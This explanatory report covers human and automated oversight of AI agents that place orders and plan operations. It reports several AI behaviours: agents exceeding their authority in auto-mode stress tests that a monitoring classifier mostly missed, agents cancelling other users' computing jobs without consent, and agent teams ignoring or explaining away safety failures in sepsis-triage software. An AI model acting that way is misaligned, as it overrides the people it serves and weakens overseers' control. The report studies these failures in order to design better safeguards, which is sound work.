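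Finer categories don't necessarily reduce approval requests, but they can stop more attacks. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, their finer gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The finer gate stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while the simpler rule stopped it in 18. The finer gate stopped the other 11 because it treated website visits as possible leaks.

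Checking a sample of actions afterwards delays nothing, but the company may already have paid for a bad order by the time a reviewer finds it, so this method suits actions that can be undone. Dayos reviews a selection of its automated tickets every two weeks. Sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If 2% of orders are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad order, and a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes has about a 45% chance of finding one. If only one order in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that the sample contains a bad order falls to 5%.

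Alarms monitor every action for unusual patterns, such as repeated failed tool calls or a burst of orders. They would probably have caught the 300 orders in one night. But they miss mistakes that look ordinary, and they go off during a real surge in demand, when the right order is unusual. IMDA therefore recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each alarm. A minor alarm can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should pause the agent.

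Someone also needs the power to stop the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists what this should include, such as withdrawing access to tools, cancelling actions that have not yet gone out and switching to manual work. Stopping the agent limits how long a fault lasts, but it can't recall an order that a supplier has already shipped. The business also needs a fallback plan, because customers keep buying. A fixed reorder rule can take over, unless it relies on a stock feed that has failed. In that case, repeating last week's quantities would be safer for a day or two. Staff can also take over, but IMDA warns that they may forget how to do the work if agents do it for long enough.

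### Limits that software enforces

Software can enforce hard limits without anyone's attention, and a spending cap is only the most obvious one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out several for agents that trade shares, including limits on the value of each order, the daily loss, the number of orders in a period and the proportion of the portfolio in one holding. Most have an equivalent in purchasing. For example, a company could limit how much of its toner comes from a single supplier. The toner agent's ordering tool could also accept only toner item numbers, so that the agent can't buy anything else.

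An approved supplier list stops an agent from ordering from a company that it or a fraudster made up, but only if the agent can't edit the list. Checking an order against the list doesn't confirm that an approved supplier's bank details are still correct.

Delayed execution gives people and alarms time to catch a mistake, as the hosting company's 48-hour delay could have done for PocketOS. If a supplier processes orders once a day at four o'clock, an order that the agent places at nine can be held until half past three without being processed any later. But a fixed delay that makes the company miss the four o'clock deadline sets the order back a full day.

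Undoing an agent's mistake can also erase work that other people have done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a later edit by someone else. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added later, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the mistake. A company that restored Monday's order records on Wednesday would lose Tuesday's orders. It is safer to reverse only the agent's change, and to call a person if anyone else has altered the same record in the meantime.

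### A limit that is too tight

A spending cap based on an ordinary week can cause a shortage when deliveries slow down. Say the toner company sets its cap at $25,200, which covers its usual order of 420 cartridges at $50 each plus 20%. Deliveries then slow down, and the agent needs 100 cartridges from the faster supplier at $56 each and 480 from the usual one, for a total of $29,600. If it places both orders on a Friday, the software sends the first but blocks the second for exceeding the cap, and the buyer doesn't approve it until Monday.

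The stock and the first order together last nine and a half days, but the second delivery now arrives on day 12. The shelf is empty for two and a half days, and the company misses 100 sales. If it earns $15 per cartridge, the cap has cost it $1,500. A better cap would have let through the 392 cartridges of the second order that fitted within the limit and held only the remaining 88 for approval. The 392 would have arrived on day nine, before the shelf was empty.

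IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is reachable. That makes sense for a deletion or a payment to a new account. But refusing a reorder can also do harm, so the default should depend on whether wrongly acting or wrongly refusing would be worse.

There is little measured evidence on this trade-off. The budget cap in the Beer Game experiments can't be used to judge it, because the simulation supplied total demand in advance. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, reports that spending limits cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the limits blocked those that exceeded the budget. The savings figure includes all the unspent money, whether or not the blocked purchases were worth making.

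### Scoring an agent's autonomy

Even with gates and limits in place, a company may not know how independently its agents work from day to day. In July 2026, Trumpler and colleagues proposed a score for supply chain agents, based on two counts from the activity log:

initiative rate = tasks the agent created itself ÷ all tasks

consultation rate = tasks on which it consulted someone ÷ all tasks

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

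The company chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which must add up to 1. If an agent carries out ten tasks, creates six of them itself and asks for advice on two, its score with equal weights is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. The framework also covers collaboration, in which a person and an agent share a task, but leaves it out of the score.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 ten-week Beer Games. In each game, one company's agent received one of five instructions, ranging from leaving the user in charge of every decision to working without the user. The other three companies' agents received the middle instruction. The table shows how cost changed as the score rose for the company whose instruction varied. The p-value is the chance of a trend at least this strong if autonomy made no difference.

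| Tier | Average cost | Estimated change in cost from score 0 to 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

Trumpler and colleagues conclude that agents further from the customer may benefit from more autonomy, while those near the customer may need closer oversight. The evidence for this is weak. They tested cost and service at four tiers, and none of the eight p-values fell below about 0.006, the usual standard after adjusting for that many comparisons. A combined test of the pattern along the chain gave a p-value of 0.015, which is suggestive at best.

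More importantly, the simulated user approved every request, so the agents never received a correction and the experiment can't show how much human oversight helps at any tier. It does give another reason to enforce gates in software. The average score was 0.83 and few runs scored low, even though in a fifth of all runs the agent had instructions to leave the user in charge at all times.

The score also measures autonomy, not risk. If an agent with 100 tasks stops asking about a $40,000 order, its score rises by 0.005, the same increase as if it stopped asking about a box of pens. The score is more useful for detecting changes. If it rises from 0.7 to 0.85 after a model update, someone should find out which questions the agent no longer asks.

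### The case for asking people less

Every approval takes time, and the person who gives it can also be wrong. A company that compares its agent with a perfect buyer will require too many approvals. The Beer Game results suggest that good agents can order better than inexperienced people, though not necessarily better than professional planners. Suppose a buyer gets 3% of $200 orders wrong, an agent gets 2% wrong, and each wrong order loses the full $200. Letting the agent place the orders then saves an average of $2 per order, before counting the buyer's time.

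Agents can save a lot of time and money. IMDA reports that an agent from the software company Cyber Sierra cut the time needed to fill in a security questionnaire at a financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees because its agent replaced another company's ticketing software. Both figures are for the companies' own products, and neither includes the cost of mistakes.

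Under the stricter test in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an agent relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its work and repairing the mistakes that reviewers miss takes less time, on average, than doing the work by hand. Suppose a buyer needs ten minutes to place an order and three to review one. If 5% of the agent's orders later need an hour of repairs, the average is 3 + 3 = 6 minutes per order, but if 15% do, it is 3 + 9 = 12 minutes, which is longer than placing the order by hand.

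An error rate also doesn't measure how quickly errors accumulate. At ten minutes an order, a buyer who misreads the stock list would need 50 hours to place 300 wrong orders, and would probably notice the mistake first. An agent can place all 300 overnight, before anyone arrives in the morning. A company that removes the buyer from routine orders can keep most of the savings, but it should cap how much the agent can order in a night, because the buyer's pace no longer limits the number of wrong orders.

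## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

A review is worth doing only if the reviewer catches enough mistakes. The worked examples above assumed a catch rate of 60%, but people who approve an agent's actions can catch a far smaller share. Experiments on this are recent, whereas companies have let planners overrule forecasting and ordering software for much longer, and some have let researchers measure how the overrides affected profits and accuracy.

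### When buyers overrule the software

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an American retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged underperforming products for removal from individual stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. The company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The stores where it followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

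The buyers did much better with new products, raising profitability by more than 23% for products in the growth stage, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Software has no sales history for a new part, but buyers often talk to the manufacturers, which also supply the dealers who repair cars under warranty. A manufacturer can therefore tell a buyer which new parts are selling before the retailer has sold any. The researchers learned about these conversations from interviews and did not test their effect in the experiment. Still, the explanation fits the results, because the buyers lost their advantage once a product had a sales history, as most of the retailer's products did.

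Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that human intervention could also raise profits overall. Buyers at a car parts chain could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. This raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation, in a sample of 17,476 products and 24 buyers. In the 2020 study, buyers had overruled the software's decision, whereas here they corrected the forecast and left the calculation to the software. That may be a better use of their knowledge, although the two experiments also concerned different decisions.

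### Large corrections and small ones

Planners most often intervene by changing a forecast. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but smaller ones often reduced it, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives separate results for the three manufacturers and the retailer. The table shows median errors as a percentage of actual sales.

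| Company | Change to the forecast | Error before | Error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers | Downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer | Upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer | Downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

The retailer's planners doubled the typical error when they raised a forecast. At the manufacturers, upward changes reduced the median error but increased the average error from 29% to 40%, because some were badly wrong.

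Small upward changes were close to guesswork. At the manufacturers, the smaller half of upward changes went in the right direction 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger half. At the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%. A planner who makes a large change usually has a specific reason, such as a promotion next week. Small changes may more often be a response to random variation, because people tend to see patterns in it. For example, a toner buyer who raises the forecast from 40 cartridges a day to 42 after one busy day is probably reacting to chance. A buyer who cuts it to 25 because a large customer is about to close for the holidays is using information that the software doesn't have.

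But the size of a change alone doesn't show whether it improves the forecast. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts at a large European retailer. Planners' large upward changes were common and often inaccurate, while their large downward changes were rarer but more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked.

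Human intervention may be particularly unsuited to short-term planning. In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*) found that people contributed least to short-range forecasts with high uncertainty and most to long-range forecasts with low uncertainty.

Most of these studies measure forecast accuracy rather than profit. A planner may raise a forecast on purpose because running out costs more than holding extra stock, and Kesavan and colleagues' later experiment confirmed that a more accurate forecast need not bring more profit. Unlike the software in these studies, an agent can read a supplier's email, so a reviewer's advantage over it is probably limited to facts that nobody has written down.

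### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers can trust software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that occasionally failed to warn them of a problem. The aid gave them a reason to stop looking for themselves, and they missed 41% of those problems, while people without the aid missed only 3%.

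People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which they reject sound advice from software after seeing it make a mistake. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. When forecasts performed poorly, people made larger corrections if they believed the forecasts came from AI rather than a traditional model, even when the two performed identically. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed by its errors.

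Some of the corrections were sensible, and people did not reject the forecasts outright. They lowered forecasts that had been too high, raised those that had been too low, and intervened less as the software improved. The harm came from their extra reaction to the label.

The same buyer can show both tendencies in one week. A buyer might approve 300 toner orders with barely a glance, see one of them cause a shortage, and then add 20% to every order for the next month, without checking in either case whether each order is right.

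### How people supervise coding agents

The largest body of data on how people supervise language model agents comes from programming. Anthropic's study of autonomy, described earlier, found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often than new users but also interrupt it more. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. However, the interruption rate overstates how often users catch a mistake, because only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

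Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, which is what the agent at PocketOS should have done. An agent needs some sign that it is unsure before it asks, so these questions don't help when it has confidently assumed the wrong delivery time.

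People supervise agents less closely on complex tasks than on simple ones. When Anthropic's customers used agents for the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many commands also run without a request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

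### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

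The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so people protecting their own company's systems might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But a buyer's task is harder in one respect, because a bad purchase order usually looks normal, while the command the testers saw was clearly dangerous.

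The decline during a session matches much older research. In experiments between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals became markedly worse at detecting them within the first half hour, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*.

Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

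Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. The drop in comments doesn't rule out better code, which would need fewer comments and so produce both trends.

### What a fluent explanation does

An agent usually explains its request, and the explanation can hide a mistake. Suppose the toner agent misses the supplier's warning that deliveries now take nine days, and recommends the usual 420 cartridges with a calculation based on five-day delivery. A buyer who checks the arithmetic will find it correct and approve the order. The quality of the prose won't help the buyer either, because a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

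Anthropic's experiment varied only the command, so it can't show how much such explanations lower the catch rate. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, in which forecasters predicted sales during promotions. They received a baseline forecast, the average increase from promotions, and additional information in figures and words. They misinterpreted the additional information, and it distracted them from the average. An agent's plausible explanation could similarly distract a buyer from a sound figure, though it may affect people differently than a set of market reports does.

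### Seventy-two seconds for each order

A buyer who approves 400 orders in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each. To check the toner order properly, the buyer has to open the stock record, the list of open orders and the supplier's recent emails. If this takes three minutes for each order, 400 orders need 20 hours, or two and a half full-time buyers. A single buyer will therefore approve most orders without checking them properly.

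If 2% of the day's 400 orders are wrong, eight are bad and 392 are good. A buyer who catches 60% of mistakes stops about five of the bad orders, while one who catches 13.6% stops about one. Either buyer may also reject good orders, about 20 a day at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the studies of overrides show that such rejections can cost money.

The catch rate also affects which orders are worth reviewing. In the earlier example, a review paid for itself when the possible loss exceeded $500. That threshold rises to about $2,200 at a catch rate of 13.6%, and to $6,000 at the 5% that Anthropic measured late in a session.

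### Planners who no longer plan

People who only approve orders get less practice at planning. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983 that designers leave people to monitor an automated system and take over when it fails, but because the system usually works, those people don't get the practice they need to take over. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people after the autopilot disengaged and the pilots responded wrongly. Crashes have many causes, and planners normally have more than a few minutes to recover, but a planner who hasn't calculated an order for two years would still struggle if the agent failed during a shortage.

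Planners may also lose the contacts that make their judgement valuable. The car parts buyers' advantage with new products seems to have come from talking to manufacturers. A buyer who spends the day approving orders has less time and less reason to talk to them.

One way to preserve both would be to have people plan new products, where they added the most value, while software handles established ones. George Mason University suggests a similar split for the car parts retailer, with buyers choosing the products and the algorithm distributing them among stores. However, there may be too few new products to keep a whole team's skills up. In the later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, only 521 of the 17,476 products, about 3%, were in the growth stage. Planners would also need to plan some established products by hand from time to time.

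### Fewer approvals, better evidence and planted errors

Giving reviewers fewer requests should help, since Anthropic's testers approved a smaller share of dangerous commands early in a session. But even then they approved about 83% of them, so reducing the number of requests is not enough. What people review may matter more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, but it suggests that they read the plans. A buyer could similarly approve a week's ordering plan for toner instead of each order.

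Companies can also be more selective about which corrections they accept. In two field experiments on pricing, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that managers' interventions could reduce profits, especially interventions that had looked likely to perform poorly beforehand. A company could therefore use past results to decide which changes need a second opinion, starting with small, unexplained increases to forecasts.

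Showing the source data lets a reviewer check the facts behind an explanation, but the promotion experiments are a reason not to attach every available record. For the toner order, showing the delivery time the agent used next to the supplier's latest message about deliveries would reveal the mistake. The designer has to know in advance which facts are likely to be wrong, so this approach works better for familiar mistakes than for new ones.

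A company can measure the catch rate directly by planting false orders in the queue, as Anthropic did with commands. Software can cancel any that a buyer approves. The company needs to plant a fair number for a precise estimate. If a buyer catches 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, but there's no way to tell from Anthropic's study, because each tester saw only one planted command.

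### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic also gave the 1,053 commands to the separate classifier that reviews each tool call in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
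| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of commands overall, so they gave even less protection as a second check than their overall rate suggests.

Evidence from ordinary use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give the agent different work. It also relies on a model to grade the harm.

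The classifier does much worse when the problem is less obvious. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, worked in auto mode on tasks where it could exceed its authority. The classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded that authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. An oversized toner order is probably more like these actions than like a command that deletes a database.

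A second model also helps little if it reads the same outdated record as the first or, like the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop, tends to miss the same mistakes. It should at least have its own access to the supplier's messages and the price list. Neither model has access to what a supplier told the buyer over the phone, so a company that replaces its human reviewers with a classifier still needs a way for buyers to record such information before the agent places an order.

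## Who is responsible when an agent's decision does harm?

When a wrong order gets past the agent, the software limits and the reviewer, someone still has to pay for it. But perhaps nobody was in charge of the whole decision, because each agent had its own task and each reviewer saw only one request.

### Teams of agents check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which one project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment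 cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would have been $1,445.

With the stronger models, the teams' software caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

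The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander leaves it to the others to act. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they discovered this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender and held consistently for only one of the five models.

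Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, but not consistently. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. In the sepsis task, teams with both caught an estimated 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, compared with 24 points more for single agents.

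A program that treated every patient would have had a perfect safety score, so part of the improvement reflects a different choice between safety and cost, which a hospital might not want. All the agents also ran on Claude models, so the results may not hold for others. Still, the same failure could easily happen in purchasing. If one agent forecasts demand, another picks the supplier and a third places the order, each can do its job correctly while none checks whether the order makes sense.

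Agents can also serve people who want different things, as when each department has its own purchasing agent and all the agents draw on one budget. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent that served everyone completed work worth 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents reached 30%, even though they could message each other. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

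Some agents went further and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a company that looked only at total output would miss the problem or even reward it.

Adding a lead agent to set priorities raised the scores of the Claude teams that shared the computing budget, but a lead did not help everywhere. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts at shared food orders and travel bookings, letting only a lead complete the order. With Opus 5, 47% of these reruns respected the request that had been ignored, compared with 46% when nothing changed. The agents often completed orders before reading the other agents' messages. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read them raised the figure to 73%, so a lead evidently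 needs the relevant facts as well as the authority to act.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, this can happen by accident or on purpose.

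The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of the crashed Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis. But federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

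The buyer who approves 400 toner orders a day is in a similar position. If one of the orders is badly wrong, the buyer's name will be next to it in the log, and a manager can call it human error. That is fair only if the buyer had the information to spot the mistake, the time to look and the power to refuse. The buyer has 72 seconds for a check that takes three minutes, so automation bias is predictable, and a new buyer would probably miss the next mistake too. Elish's idea does not excuse a reviewer who had all three and still didn't look. Companies can shift blame in the same way, and the arguments after the PocketOS and Amazon outages were partly about whether to blame the agent, its supplier or the customer's own permissions.

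### One wrong order: must the company pay?

Suppose the toner agent makes the unit mistake described earlier and orders 4,800 cartridges instead of 480 from its usual supplier, at a cost of $240,000 instead of $24,000. The supplier's software accepts the order immediately, and the cartridges leave the warehouse before anyone at the toner company notices.

In the United States, the company will struggle to argue that, because no person placed the order, it never agreed to buy them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets software form a contract even if nobody on either side reviewed the terms. The act, which dates from 1999, calls such software an "electronic agent", and its official commentary treats the software as a tool of whoever uses it. A federal law of 2000 also recognises these contracts, as long as the software's action is legally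 attributable to the party being bound.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, takes a similar approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to deny this attribution.

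In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision concerned misleading information rather than an order, and it doesn't bind other courts, but a company that blames its agent should expect a similar argument to be rejected.

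A more serious objection arises when an agent chooses the terms of a contract itself. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. This argument would not help the toner company much, because it opened an account with the supplier and has paid for the agent's earlier orders. It might help a company whose agent was told only to "keep the office running" and signed a three-year lease.

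The size of the order gives the company that ordered the toner a better argument. Under general US contract law, a buyer can sometimes cancel a contract made by mistake if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. Under a similar rule in the UNCITRAL model law, the supplier may not rely on an action that the company could not reasonably have expected, if the supplier knew or should have known that the company did not expect it. The order for 4,800 cartridges was more than eleven times the usual 420, so a salesperson would probably have telephoned to check.

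If only software handled the order, it is less clear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in 2020, in Quoine v B2C2, after software had executed cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer had known when writing the trading program, and let the trades stand. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but no programmer decided in advance how a language model should treat an order for 4,800 cartridges. A court would have to consider something else, perhaps what the company knew when it set up the agent.

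The same argument fails for believable mistakes. If the agent orders 680 cartridges instead of 580, the supplier has no reason to suspect an error, and the company will have to pay.

A company can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on a check with its suppliers, such as a phone call for any order more than twice the usual size. Under the US act, the company can cancel the order if it did its own part and the supplier skipped an agreed check that would have revealed the error. The May draft of *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute had not approved it.

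### Can it recover the loss from the provider?

The toner company may next turn to the provider, the company that supplied the agent, but it first has to establish what went wrong. The model may have ignored a clear label on the quantity field, or the provider may have described the field without giving its unit. The toner company's own staff may also have connected the wrong field, in which case it has nobody else to claim from. If the provider built the agent on another company's model, the toner company may have no contract with the model's developer.

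Even when the vendor is clearly at fault, the customer may recover little. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's total liability at the past twelve months' fees. The 4,320 surplus cartridges cost $216,000. If the agent costs $500 a month, the vendor would owe at most $6,000, less than 3% of the purchase cost. If the supplier took the surplus back for a 15% restocking fee, the loss would fall to $32,400, but the capped payment would still cover less than a fifth of it.

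There is a reasonable case for such caps. The vendor charges the same fee whether a customer uses the agent for $200 orders or $200,000 ones, and only the customer can decide how much the agent may spend. A daily spending limit of $25,200, as in the earlier example, would have stopped the order for 4,800 cartridges. The case is weaker when a vendor replaces the underlying model overnight and the agent starts making more mistakes, since the customer can neither foresee nor prevent the change. A customer with some bargaining power could ask for notice of model changes, access to the logs and a higher liability cap for losses that follow an unannounced change. It should also check its insurance policy, because some insurers have begun to exclude losses caused by AI.

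### Who pays an injured third party?

Planning decisions can also injure people. Suppose a warehouse company's maintenance agent postpones a brake inspection on a forklift truck, and the truck later hits a visiting driver. The driver has no contract with the warehouse company or the agent's provider, so the liability cap doesn't apply to the driver's claim. The driver could sue the warehouse company, if it was careless in relying on the agent, or the provider.

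From 9 December 2026, new product liability rules in the European Union will make it easier for the driver to claim against the provider. Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The driver will have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the driver harm, but not that the provider was careless. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the driver shows that a defect is likely. The provider can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability.

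Under the directive, a company that builds an agent for its own use counts as the manufacturer, and so can a company that substantially modifies an agent it bought. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable if the model was the defective component.

The directive would not help the toner company. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It may be hard to determine when that happened for an agent that its provider updates every month.

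In the European Union, claims against the company that used the agent still depend mostly on national law, and the injured person usually has to prove that the company was careless. The European Commission proposed a law to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the United States, state law mainly governs these questions, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

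### Which planning uses are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how providers build AI systems and how deployers, the organisations that use them, run them. Breaking its rules can lead to fines, but the act doesn't decide who compensates a victim. Its most demanding rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, mainly those used for purposes listed in its Annex III and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

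Two entries in Annex III matter most for operational planning. One covers AI used to make decisions affecting working conditions, promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The other covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The classifications in the table are interpretations of the act, except for the fire alarm, which is an example from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

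| Planning use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering toner or choosing between approved suppliers | No | Annex III doesn't list it |
| Filling shifts by availability alone | Probably not | It doesn't depend on behaviour or traits |
| Giving the best routes to the fastest drivers | Yes | It allocates tasks by individual behaviour |
| Recommending dismissal for lateness | Yes | It affects the end of a work contract |
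| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It protects critical infrastructure directly |
| Ordering office supplies for an electricity company | No | It has no safety function |

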